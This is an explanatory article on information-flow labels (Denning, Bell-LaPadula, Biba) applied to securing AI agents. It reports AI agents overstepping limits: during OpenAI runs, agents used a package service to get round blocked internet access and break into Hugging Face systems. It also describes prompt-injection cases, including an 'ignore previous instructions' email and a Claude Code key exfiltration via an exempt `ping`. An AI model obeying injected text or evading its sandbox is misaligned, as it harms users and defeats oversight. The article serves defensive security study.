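# Confidentiality and Integrity Labels for AI Data Flows: Denning's Lattice and the Decentralised Label Model

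## Why permission checks do not control where data goes

Information-flow control is a set of computer security techniques for restricting where data may go after a program has read it. A system using them attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when a program copies or combines data, and checks the label before the data leaves the system or triggers an action. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the field its standard mathematical model. Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000) described a version for people who do not trust each other and have no common authority to set the rules. Researchers now draw on both for AI agents, programs that let a language model read a user's files and messages and act on the user's behalf.

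Most computer systems protect data with access control, which checks permissions when a program requests access. Usually, each file has a list of the users who may read it and the users who may change it. When a program opens a file to read it, the operating system checks whether the user running the program is on the list. If so, the program gets the content, and the list no longer restricts what the program does with that content.

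### Reading a file and passing it on

Denning objected that the access control of her day governed immediate access "without taking into account information flow paths implied by" the rights already granted. An example from the lecture slides of Ravi Sandhu, a computer security researcher, shows such a path. User A may read file F and write to file G. User B may read G but not F. A runs a program that contains a Trojan horse, a hidden function that A does not know about. Because the program runs with A's rights, it can read F and copy the content into G. B then opens G and reads the content of F. Every permission check gave the correct answer, but each covered only a single access, and none covered the route from F to B that the two files' access lists together created.

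Choosing more carefully which programs get access does not solve the problem, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. To keep a file confidential through access control, its owner would have to admit only programs that will not leak its content. Those are the programs that already obey an information-flow policy, and an access check cannot identify them. Encryption has a similar gap, since it protects data on the way to a recipient but gives no assurance about what the recipient's software does after decrypting it. Sabelfeld and Myers still consider access control useful, but not as a substitute for controlling information flow.

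Another fix is to block a program from communicating with anything outside it. This would keep a tax program from leaking a tax return, but the program also couldn't file the return. Myers and Liskov discuss the Java sandbox, which confined downloaded code this way. It largely stopped applications from sharing data, because it restricted all data equally, regardless of how much protection each piece needed.

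Access control also has a theoretical problem, which Denning mentions but does not emphasise. Harrison and colleagues had shown that for access control in its general form, it may be undecidable whether a right to an object will ever leak to a given process, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Denning therefore looked for restrictions that would make a system's security decidable and easy to decide, which led to her labels and the rules for combining them.

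### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes the software that developers build around a model to turn it into an agent. Four parts of its account matter here.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. To call a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding application determines whether to carry out the call. The conversation history is the list of messages so far: the developer's instructions, the user's task, the model's replies and tool calls, and the results that tools returned. The context is the text the model receives when the agent queries it. In a simple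 agent, this is the entire history. The planner is the part of the agent that determines the next step, usually by querying the model.

These parts run in a loop:

1. The planner sends the conversation history to the model, together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If it returns a tool call, the application runs the tool and appends the result to the history.
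4. The planner goes back to the first step, until the model gives a final answer.

In this simple design, whatever a tool returns stays in the history, and the model receives it again before every later decision. So a file the agent opened in the first minute can affect an email it writes in the tenth.

Agents make Denning's problem harder in one respect. A reviewer can look for the routes through an ordinary program in its code, but an agent works out its course of action while it runs, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out. Whoever grants the permissions therefore does not yet know which routes the agent will take. Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so a right to read a document need not include a right to transmit it. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The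 system records this correctly, but then issues the agent a credential marked only "may send mail". The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver the summary whether the agent addressed it to Alice or to Bob.

A careful system should also check the recipient. This helps when the acceptable recipients are known in advance and do not depend on the content, but often they do depend on it. The same colleague may be an appropriate recipient for one document but not another, and a mail service that receives only a finished paragraph has no record of which documents went into it.

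*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes two such routes. In the first, an attacker hid instructions in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then read. The instructions told the agent to open a file of secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether a server is reachable. Looking up the server's name was enough to send the keys to a machine the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but `ping` was on its list of exempt commands.

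The second case had no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation runs at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents could not connect to the internet directly. But they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outbound requests. The agents used it to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is Sandhu's example on a larger scale, with the package service in place of file G. The position paper classes the failure under several principles, including flow, so labels alone might not have prevented it.

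### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads, written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction for the model to ignore its previous instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent reads and sends mail, both of which the user has allowed it to do.

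Models cannot reliably ignore instructions that they find in data. Developers train them to do so, which reduces the number of successful attacks. But a model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, and persistent attackers have kept finding ways around the markers that are supposed to separate them. Agents also often need to follow instructions that they come across, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. For example, an agent cannot use a tool without its documentation, which is text from outside that changes what the agent does. An agent that summarises a bug report may find that the report depends on a second one, and rightly decide to read both. Christodorescu and colleagues think such cases differ from attacks in where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

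*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof of the point about origin. Suppose the model sees exactly the same text and request in two runs. In the first, the document was written by a colleague with the right to order a certain action. In the second, it was written by an attacker without that right. A deterministic defence that looks only at the text and the request must make the same decision in both runs. If it allows the action, it allows an unauthorised one in the second run, and if it refuses, it blocks a legitimate one in the first. The system therefore has to record who wrote the document, and keep that record outside the model.

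The proof assumes that the model may behave in the worst possible way, so it rules out a guarantee that the model will resist attacks but tells us little about how often a well-trained model falls for one. Data can also leak without an attack. *APPA* (2026), a paper on flow control for agents, lists hallucination and flawed reasoning alongside prompt injection as causes that can turn routine read access into unauthorised disclosure. A check on the flow of data can be applied without identifying which of these is the cause.

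### The running example

Ana's assistant is an agent of the kind just described. It can read two files and a web page, and it can send email.

| Source | Who may read it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | Ana, Ben, Chen | trusted |
| File 2 | Ana, Ben, Dee | trusted |
| Web page | anyone | untrusted |

The web page contains an injected instruction. The assistant is not listed as a reader because it handles the files on Ana's behalf. Myers and Liskov make the same choice in their model, where a program's manipulating data does not count as releasing it, and a leak happens only when information leaves the system.

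Ana asks the assistant for a summary of both files, to go out by email. Three questions follow from this.

- May the summary go to Ben?
- May it go to Chen?
- May the assistant send the email after it has read the web page?

Simple access control allows all of them because each step is permitted: Ana may read both files, anyone may read the page, and the assistant may send email. It would still allow the email if the recipient were a stranger. A check that considers the content needs a record of what went into the summary and what the model had read when it tried to send the email.

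### Terms and notation

A label, which Denning calls a security class, is a mark on data. A confidentiality label shows who may learn the data, and an integrity label shows how far its sources are trusted. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the two as mirror images, with confidentiality keeping information away from the wrong destinations and integrity keeping out information from the wrong sources. Each row of the table in the running example gives one label of each kind.

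The flow order A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret, because anyone may put a public fact into a secret file, but putting a secret into a public file is a leak. A confidentiality label can also be a reader set, which lists the people who may read the data. Data that anyone may read can flow to a place that only Ana, Ben and Chen can read. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted text can safely go into an untrusted document, but untrusted text must not be treated as trusted. Costa and colleagues use the same direction. Other writers put trusted at the top of the integrity order, so the order in their formulas must be reversed to match the one used here.

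The join A ⊔ B is the least restrictive label that keeps every restriction of both A and B. Data made from two sources, one labelled A and the other B, gets this label. The next section introduces the lattice and the rules for joins.

Denning defines information as flowing from one class to another whenever information in the first affects the value of information in the second. Information therefore flows from file 1 into a summary of it, even if the summary repeats none of the file's sentences.

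A principal is a user, group, role or organisation that can own data, read it or grant authority. Ana, Ben, Chen and Dee are principals. Declassification means deliberately loosening a confidentiality label, as when a hospital publishes an average computed from its patients' records. Endorsement means deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted, for example after someone has reviewed a downloaded document.

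The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything in a system that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it in its glossary as the "totality of protection mechanisms", including hardware, firmware and software. Myers and Liskov observe that under conventional security every program is part of the TCB for confidentiality, because only its own correct behaviour keeps it from passing on what it has read.

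For an agent, that would put the language model in the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a guard correctly refuses access 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1 per cent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component outside the base. The base contains the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. A system that relies on labels must also trust the labels and the code that passes them along. If someone marks Ana's web page as trusted by mistake, the reference monitor will correctly apply its rules to the wrong label.

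## Confidentiality labels as a lattice

Once Ana's files have labels, a reference monitor needs rules for combining them and for comparing the result with a destination. Denning looked for rules under which a system would be secure as long as each operation passed its own check. Her model has five components:

- **Objects** hold information. They may be files, segments of memory or single program variables, depending on how finely the designer wants to track data. A user can also count as an object.
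- **Processes** are running programs, which cause all flows of information.
- **Security classes** are the labels. Every object has one.
- **The class-combining operator** takes two classes and gives the class of anything computed from both.
- **The flow relation** states, for each pair of classes, whether information in one may flow to the other.

Denning writes ⊕ for the operator and → for the relation, which appear here as ⊔ and ⊑. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that violates the relation. Suppose a program computes a value from objects labelled A₁ to Aₙ and stores it in an object labelled B. The requirement is then:

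A₁ ⊔ A₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ ⊑ B

The model covers information that operations transfer between objects, for example by copying a value or sending a message. It excludes covert channels, such as one process signalling to another by slowing the machine down.

### The four assumptions

So far the flow relation could be any list of permitted pairs. Denning adds four assumptions and supports the first and last with short programs that a policy would treat inconsistently without those assumptions. In these programs, `b := a` copies the value of a into b. Lowercase letters stand for objects and capitals for their classes.

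Her first assumption is that the flow relation is a partial order, which requires three properties:

- **Reflexive:** A ⊑ A. The statement `a := a` changes nothing, so a policy cannot sensibly forbid it.
- **Transitive:** if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. The program `b := a; c := b` copies a into c in two steps. A policy that permits both steps should also permit `c := a`, which has the same effect on c.
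- **Antisymmetric:** if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A = B. When information may move freely in both directions between two classes, one of them is redundant.

Denning also assumes that the number of classes is finite, as it is in any practical system. Sandhu points out in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) that users can still create as many files as they like, because the limit applies only to classes.

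The third assumption is that there is a lowest class, from which information may flow to any class. Constants, such as the 0 in `b := 0`, naturally belong to it. Sandhu adds the examples of public bulletin boards and the operating system's version number. A designer with nothing to put in this class can leave it empty.

The last assumption is that the combining operator gives a least upper bound. For it to be an upper bound, both A and B must be able to flow to A ⊔ B. Consider `c := a + b`. If b is 0, this statement does the same as `c := a`, so a policy that permits the addition must also permit the copy. For it to be the least upper bound, A ⊔ B must be able to flow to every class C that can receive A and B separately. Denning's program for this is:

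`c1 := a; c2 := b; c := c1 * c2`

All three objects on the left have class C. The policy permits the first two statements, and the third only combines values already in C. At the end, c contains information from both a and b, so A ⊔ B ⊑ C must hold.

A lattice also needs a meet, A ⊓ B, which is the most restrictive label that can flow to both A and B. Denning constructs it as the join of all classes that can flow to both. This join exists because there are finitely many such classes and at least one, the lowest class. Each of them can flow to A, so by the least-upper-bound property their join can too, and the same holds for B. The join is therefore the greatest lower bound of A and B. Joining all the classes in the system gives a highest class, from which information cannot flow to any other.

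These properties reduce the number of checks. Several sources may each flow into an object exactly when the join of their labels may. One source may flow into several objects exactly when it may flow to the meet of their labels. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so the system can check each operation by comparing labels and doesn't have to search for indirect routes like the one from file F through file G. Denning thereby avoids the undecidability that Harrison and colleagues found in general access control.

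### Fixed and changing labels

Denning allows two ways of attaching a label to an object. Under static binding, the object keeps its label whatever it contains, so the system checks the requirement above before a value flows in and blocks the flow if the requirement is not met. Under dynamic binding, the label changes with the contents, so the system raises the object's label until the requirement is met.

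Ana's assistant would need both static and dynamic labels. A draft of the summary should have a dynamic label, because its restrictions depend on which files went into it. Ben's mailbox should have a static one, because receiving a confidential message does not change who reads the mailbox. Denning considers a purely dynamic system impractical, since an unclassified user could then gain a higher clearance by opening a top secret file.

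If all the sources have static labels, a compiler can check a program before it runs. Denning gives a reason for preferring this to checks at run time. A program with access to a secret can deliberately attempt forbidden operations and vary the number of attempts according to the secret. If the system logs the operations it stops, the program's owner may be able to work out the secret from the log.

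Changing a label can leak information too. Sandhu describes a process labelled secret that relabels an unclassified file as secret. Unclassified users can no longer see the file, so a Trojan horse in the process can send them a message by choosing which files to relabel. An unclassified process can safely relabel the same file, because its decision cannot depend on anything secret.

### Levels, categories and their product

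Under Denning's assumptions, the designer can choose the classes. The simplest choice is a line of levels, such as the military's unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. The meet of two levels is the lower one and the join is the higher one, so a document that draws on secret and confidential sources is secret.

Denning uses sets of categories to keep medical records from the finance department and financial records from the doctors, because levels cannot do both. In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each subset of {medical, financial, criminal} is a class, which gives eight classes. Information may flow from one class to another if the second includes every category in the first. Medical information may therefore flow to an object labelled {medical, financial}, but not to one labelled {financial}. The classes {medical} and {financial} are incomparable,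 because neither may flow to the other. Their join is their union, {medical, financial}, and their meet is their intersection, the empty set, which means public.

A product lattice combines levels and categories. Each label is a pair, and one label may flow to another only if both of its parts may. For example:

(secret, {medical}) ⊔ (confidential, {financial}) = (secret, {medical, financial})

The result is more restrictive than either input. The meet of the same two labels is (confidential, ∅). ADEPT, an early secure operating system, used a product of this kind.

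Product lattices grow quickly. Sandhu cites one based on military practice, with four levels and eight categories. This gives 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, but only 21 were in use.

### Reader sets and the summary

The labels on Ana's files are reader sets. They are ordered in the opposite direction to category sets, because adding a category restricts the data more, while adding a reader restricts it less. Data with reader set A may flow to a place with reader set B if everyone in B is also in A. The join is the intersection of the two sets, and the meet is their union. The lowest label is the set of all readers, and the highest is the empty set.

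| Lattice | A ⊑ B when | Join | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | A is no higher than B | the higher level | the lower level |
| Categories | A is a subset of B | union | intersection |
| Levels and categories | both parts may flow | join of each part | meet of each part |
| Reader sets | B is a subset of A | intersection | union |

Listing the people each label excludes turns reader sets into category sets. For example, among Ana, Ben, Chen and Dee, file 1's label excludes Dee and file 2's label excludes Chen, so the label on a summary of both files excludes Chen and Dee.

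This answers the first two questions from the running example. The label of the summary is:

{Ana, Ben, Chen} ⊔ {Ana, Ben, Dee} = {Ana, Ben}

The summary may go to Ben, because {Ben} is a subset of {Ana, Ben}. It may not go to Chen, who has no right to read file 2. A single email to both would also fail, because the meet of the two destinations is {Ben, Chen} and Chen is not a permitted reader. Reading the web page doesn't change who may receive the summary, because everyone may read the page and a join with the lowest label changes nothing. Integrity labels determine whether the assistant may still send email after reading the page.

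The answer about Chen would be the same if file 2 had contributed only a date. Using more files could leave fewer readers. If the assistant also drew on a file that only Ana and Dee may read, only Ana could read the result. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, describes a design by Hinke and Schaefer for a secure database on the Multics operating system. They observed that strict flow control would give each new file the intersection of the access lists of everything its process had read. They advised against it because users would tend to end up writing data that only they could read.

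### Bell and LaPadula's read and write rules

The best-known way of enforcing such an order is older than Denning's paper. Bell and LaPadula (1973) reported the first results of their work at MITRE, a research organisation, in *Secure Computer Systems*. Bell (2005) dates the modelling to 1972 to 1975 in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*. The US Air Force sponsored the work as part of an effort to build computers that could hold information at several levels of classification.

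Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the model precisely. Each user has a fixed clearance and a current level, which may be lower. Two rules then restrict access:

- **The simple security property:** a user may read an object only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification.
- **The star property:** an untrusted user may write only to objects at or above the user's current level, and may read only objects at or below it.

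The users in these rules include programs running on a person's behalf. On its own, the restriction on reading would not stop a Trojan horse from copying a secret file into an unclassified one. The star property prevents this by forbidding the program to write to the unclassified file. A program can both read and write an object only if it runs at exactly the object's level.

In Denning's terms, the rules allow a process with label P to read a and write b only if A ⊑ P ⊑ B. By transitivity, A ⊑ B, so every flow from a to b is permitted, including the implicit flows that a program causes through its choice of branch. The system therefore does not need to track what the program does with the data.

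For the same reason, the rules block many harmless operations. A process running at secret cannot copy an unclassified phone list into another unclassified file, because the system does not track which of the process's inputs went into the output. Sandhu notes that a person with a secret clearance must log in at the unclassified level to copy the list. If Ana's assistant ran with the label {Ana, Ben}, it could read both files, but it could not email Chen to arrange lunch.

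People are exempt from the star property when they write by hand, because the military trusts cleared staff to leave secrets out of an unclassified document. The model also allows trusted programs to break the rule, and relies on them to reclassify documents and remove sensitive parts. Landwehr thought the main problem with the model was what it disallowed, and that it gave little guidance on which programs to trust. A system built on it therefore had to restrict useful functions severely or rely heavily on exceptions.

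### Policies that are not lattices

An organisation may start with a list of permitted flows that does not form a lattice. Suppose that Ana's system has only four labels, one each for file 1, file 2, Ana's mailbox and Ben's mailbox, and that information from either file may go to either mailbox. A draft summary of both files then has no suitable label, because labelling it for either mailbox would prevent it from going to the other. Neither mailbox label is less restrictive than the other, so the files' labels have no join.

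Denning, Denning and Graham (1976), in *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies*, give a method for repairing such policies:

1. Replace each class with the set of all classes that may flow into it, including itself. File 1 becomes {file 1}, file 2 becomes {file 2}, and Ben's mailbox becomes {file 1, file 2, Ben's mailbox}.
2. Order these sets by inclusion. Classes that may flow to each other get the same set, so they merge.
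3. Add the empty set as the lowest class and the set of all classes as the highest.
4. For each pair of sets with no least upper bound, take all the sets that contain both of them, and add the intersection of those sets. Repeat until every pair has a join.

Here the last step adds {file 1, file 2}. Data with this label may come from both files and may go to both mailboxes, so the label serves the same purpose as the reader set {Ana, Ben}. In the paper's ten-class example, the method merges three classes into one and adds four sets.

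The method leaves the set of permitted flows between the original classes unchanged. It works for any policy that is finite, reflexive and transitive. Denning and colleagues wrote that they knew of no policy that failed these conditions.

### Data that must pass a reviewer

Later writers found policies that do not satisfy these assumptions. Sandhu describes one in which secret information may reach the public only after a sanitising process has removed the sensitive parts. Information may flow from secret to the sanitiser and from the sanitiser to public, but not directly from secret to public, so the flow relation is not transitive. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. The body of a message must pass through the encryption unit, but the header goes through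 a separate bypass because the network must be able to read it to deliver the message. No information may get from the private side to the network by any other path.

Denning's argument for transitivity does not cover these cases. In her program `b := a; c := b`, the intermediate object passes the value on unchanged, but a reviewer may alter a document or refuse to release it. Requiring transitivity would defeat the policy, because secret information could then flow to public without review. Since public information may already flow to secret, antisymmetry would merge the two classes.

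The method for deriving a lattice does not help either, because under the derived order the reviewer could not publish anything. The reviewer's set would contain the secret class, since secret documents may go to the reviewer, but the public set would not, since secret documents may not go directly to the public. The public set therefore could not include all of the reviewer's set, as the order requires for a flow from the reviewer to the public.

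Some nontransitive policies fit into a lattice, depending on what the missing flow means. *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, by Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, separates policies that require data to pass a reviewer from policies that forbid the data from ever arriving. The second kind includes a social network's rule that friends may see someone's personal data but friends of friends may not. Suppose Ana shares her data with Ben and Ben shares his with Chen, but Ana's data must never reach Chen.

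Ahmadpanah and colleagues handle this by giving each person one label for the data they supply and another for the data they may receive. Ana's data starts with the label {Ana} and Ben's with {Ben}. Ben may receive anything whose label is a subset of {Ana, Ben}, and Chen anything whose label is a subset of {Ben, Chen}. Ben can therefore pass his own data to Chen, but not Ana's data or anything he made from both. The order on labels is set inclusion, which is transitive. The construction works because Ana's data keeps its own label when Ben holds it, instead of taking on a fixed label shared by everything he holds.

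This doesn't work for the reviewer, whose job is to release material that came from a secret source. Rushby instead gives up transitivity and uses a definition by Haigh and Young that considers the whole sequence of actions. An action on the private side of the encryption device may affect the network only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. When the flow relation is transitive, Haigh and Young's definition reduces to the ordinary definition of multilevel security.

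The definition requires data to pass through the right component, but Rushby treats what that component must do as a separate problem. A reviewer who approved every document unread would therefore satisfy the definition. According to Sandhu, systems typically keep the lattice and treat such releases as exceptions to it, which is the approach behind declassification.

### Averages and aggregates

The combining operator has a different weakness. The label of a result depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on what the program computed from them. Suppose only the payroll officer and the employee concerned can read each salary in a company. Only the payroll officer can then read the average of 200 salaries, although the company might be happy to publish it. Even `a - a`, which is always 0, gets the label of `a`.

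Denning chose this deliberately and argued that it loses no generality. She says a designer who wants the label to depend on the function can get the same effect from a suitable set of processes, and she refers to her doctoral thesis for the details. This may show that the model can represent such a policy, but someone still has to decide which functions give harmless results, and that is harder than it looks. Landwehr reports studies showing that databases which answer questions about counts and averages are relatively easy to compromise. For example, suppose the average salary of ten people is 50,000 and the average without Dee is 48,000. Each average looks harmless by itself, but anyone who has both can work out that Dee earns 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000.

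Labels can also be too permissive, when pieces of information are harmless individually but sensitive in combination. Landwehr calls this the aggregation problem. He imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified on its own, but the two together might be top secret. In every lattice, the join of unclassified and unclassified is unclassified, because the least upper bound of a class with itself is the same class.

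Denning's paper contains a partial answer. In a database of names and salaries, she gives the names one class and the salaries another, so a list of names with salaries gets the join of the two. Some users could then see the names and others the salaries, while only a few could see who earns what. This works if the designer has foreseen the combination and given its parts different labels. But anyone who may read both the names and the salaries may also read the combined list, because the least-upper-bound assumption requires that any place which can receive both parts can receive their combination. This makes some sense, since a person who has both lists may be able to match them up without help, but the designer must then keep anyone who shouldn't see the combined list from reading both parts.

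The Chinese Wall policy, which Sandhu describes, limits what consultants who work for competing companies can read. A new consultant may read confidential information about any bank. Once the consultant has read one bank's information, the system denies access to every other bank's but still allows access to an oil company's. The restriction depends on what the consultant has already read, so the system must keep a record of it. Someone also has to decide beforehand which companies compete.

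## Integrity labels and the combined order

Bell and LaPadula's rules stop secret data from leaking, but they do little to protect it from damage. The star property lets an unclassified program write to a secret file, so, as Sandhu points out, the program could corrupt the file, perhaps by accident. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level.

Confidentiality labels don't protect public data that has to be right. Kenneth Biba's MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, and military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database, but hardly anyone should be able to change it. No confidentiality level achieves both. At the lowest level, any unclassified program could alter the routes. A higher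 level would hide them from unclassified users but still let those users' programs write to the file. Biba therefore gave data a second label, based on the harm that tampering could cause.

### Biba's rules

Under Biba's strict integrity policy, every process and every piece of data has an integrity level. A process may read only data at its own level or higher, and may write only to data at its own level or lower. These are Bell and LaPadula's rules with reading and writing swapped.

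The restriction on writing prevents direct sabotage, and the restriction on reading prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted process reads bad data and does the damage itself. Biba compares the two kinds of sabotage to a knife attack and poison hidden in food. A further rule lets a process call another only if the other's level is no higher than its own, because otherwise an untrusted process could get a trusted one to act for it.

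With trusted ⊑ untrusted, a process labelled P may read a and write b only if A ⊑ P ⊑ B. This is the same formula as for confidentiality.

Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a process read anything, but lowers the process's integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read. A process labelled P that reads data labelled A gets the label P ⊔ A, and from then on it can write only to places that may receive data with this label. Biba proved that data cannot gain integrity by passing through a chain of processes, because each process ends up no more trusted than the object it read and can write only to objects no more trusted than itself.

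Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A process that reads one file can lose the right to change other files it needs for its work, and the only remedy is to restart it. Strict integrity blocks the read instead, so the process can carry on without the data, but a trusted process can't read much of what is on the system.

He also described a ring policy, which keeps all labels fixed and restricts writes and calls but not reads, so each process must check whether the data it reads is sound. An ordinary program can do some of this checking by rejecting malformed input, but a language model cannot reliably ignore instructions in the data it reads.

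Suppose Ana's assistant starts out trusted and only a trusted process may call the email tool. The three policies then give different results:

| Policy | Assistant opens the web page | Assistant then sends email |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | refused | allowed |
| Low-water mark | allowed, but the assistant becomes untrusted | refused |
| Ring | allowed, and the assistant stays trusted | allowed |

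Under the low-water mark, the order of the steps matters. The assistant could send the email first and read the page afterwards.

In 1981, Landwehr found little practical experience with integrity policies. Two secure operating systems then in development, KSOS and SCOMP, were to enforce strict integrity with only three levels: administrator, operator and user. It was unclear how their designers would assign these levels to objects. Bonyun had already argued that strict integrity would be too restrictive to be useful.

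### Which label goes at the top

Biba put high integrity at the top of the order. Data that combines several sources then gets the lowest of their levels, which is a meet, whereas confidentiality labels combine by a join. Sandhu observes that nothing about integrity requires this arrangement. Turning the order over puts trusted at the bottom and untrusted at the top, and information then flows upwards for both kinds of label. The rule for mixtures becomes:

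trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

This matches public ⊔ secret = secret, so a system can use one join for both.

Some recent papers, including *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), keep Biba's arrangement and put untrusted at the bottom of the integrity order. *SPA* combines two labels by taking the join of their confidentiality parts and the meet of their integrity parts, and its flow rule compares the integrity parts in the opposite direction from the confidentiality parts. This system makes the same decisions as one that uses a single join. But if a programmer mixed the conventions by putting trusted at the top and still using a single join, the join of trusted and untrusted would be trusted, so a paragraph copied from an attacker's page into Ana's file would be labelled trusted.

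Integrity labels can also be sets. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who may have written to the data. When an agent combines two documents, anyone who could have written to either may have influenced the result, so the join of two writer sets is their union. If Ana and Ben can edit one document and Ben and Chen can edit another, text drawn from both has the writer set {Ana, Ben, Chen}. The join of two reader sets is instead their intersection. Principals may disagree about which writers to trust, and labels with owners can record these disagreements.

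### The four combined labels

A product lattice combines the two kinds of label in the same way as it combines levels and categories. With two integrity labels and two confidentiality labels, there are four pairs:

```
            (untrusted, secret)
             /              \
 (trusted, secret)     (untrusted, public)
             \              /
             (trusted, public)
```

Information may flow upwards along the lines. Trusted public data may go anywhere. Untrusted secret data may go only to places that are cleared for secrets and accept untrusted data. The two labels in the middle, (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), are incomparable because secret data must not reach the public and untrusted data must not be treated as trusted. Their join is (untrusted, secret).

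Costa and colleagues give an example of each middle label. A search of a company's internal database returns trusted, confidential data, and a web search returns untrusted, public data. An agent that has done both is at the top of the lattice, where it can send data to the fewest places.

The confidentiality and integrity parts of a label must stay separate. If one scale served for both, anything marked "secret" would count as both highly confidential and high in integrity. Bell and LaPadula's rules would let information flow only up the scale, and Biba's would let it flow only down. Sandhu notes that a process could then read and write only at its own level, so no information could pass between levels.

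Biba's names for his integrity levels, top secret, secret and confidential, make this confusion more likely. Landwehr thought them unfortunate, because data with "top secret" integrity might not be secret. The transport routes, for example, are open to everyone but need strong protection against changes.

### May the assistant email Ben?

Ana's own request also needs a label. Costa and colleagues treat messages from the user as trusted and public by default. The labels in the running example are then:

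| Item | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted | anyone |
| File 1 | trusted | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| File 2 | trusted | Ana, Ben, Dee |
| Web page | untrusted | anyone |
| Context after both files | trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Context after both files and the page | untrusted | Ana, Ben |

The last two rows are context labels, each the join of the labels of everything the model has been shown so far. Reading the web page changes only the integrity part, from trusted to untrusted. This happens even if the summary contains nothing from the page, because the page may have influenced how the model wrote the summary or whether it sent it.

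The answer to the third question is therefore no, if the system requires a trusted context for sending email. Ben is an allowed reader of the summary, so the confidentiality check passes, but the integrity check fails because untrusted ⊑ trusted is false.

Whether a system should require both checks is debatable. Costa and colleagues point out that a check on readers does not prevent prompt injection but does limit the damage, because injected text cannot make the agent send data to someone who is not allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if either check passes. Under this rule, the email to Ben would be sent. It would not leak anything, but the web page could still have changed what the summary tells Ben.

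The stricter approach can make an agent much less useful. Girrens and Wang tested label checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and attacks them with injected instructions. With the checks on, no attack of the type they tested succeeded, but the share of tasks their agent completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. This was mainly because the integrity check rejected plans in which an important action used data from outside. Many legitimate tasks work this way, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email.

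### Provenance, correctness and authority

People use "integrity" for at least three properties of a piece of text. Provenance concerns who could have influenced it, correctness whether it is true, and authority whether an agent may take instructions from it. An integrity label records provenance. The other two can come apart from it, as three cases show:

| Case | Integrity label | Correct? | May it give instructions? |
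|---|---|---|---|
| Ben enters the wrong budget in file 1 | trusted | no | depends on what Ben may order |
| An unknown website gives the right train time | untrusted | yes | no |
| The model misreports a deadline from files 1 and 2 | trusted | no | no |

Biba did not claim that integrity implied correctness. He compared it to integrity in a person, which means keeping to some standard, whether or not the standard is a good one. His policies protect a program from later corruption, on the assumption that someone has already found it to work properly. One variant in the MITRE report blocks nothing and only records, for each object, the lowest integrity level of any information that could have been used to change it. This is a simple form of provenance, and Ben's budget figure would get the highest integrity level under it.

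Ben may be entitled to ask Ana's assistant for a copy of the summary but not to have it pay a supplier. A label with only two values cannot express this difference in authority. If file 1 contains a line from Ben requesting a payment, the context stays trusted after the assistant reads the file, and the integrity check would let the payment through.

The train time, by contrast, remains untrusted even if it is accurate, because its label depends on where the text came from. The assistant can still show Ana the time, but under the strict rule someone must endorse it before the assistant uses it to book a ticket.

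Girrens and Wang show that outside facts can be unsafe to use even if the assistant never obeys outside instructions. Suppose an attacker changes the bank account number on an invoice. The invoice contains no instruction for the assistant to refuse, so it follows the user's plan exactly and pays the attacker. A provenance label on the account number would catch this, because it shows that an outsider could have chosen the value.

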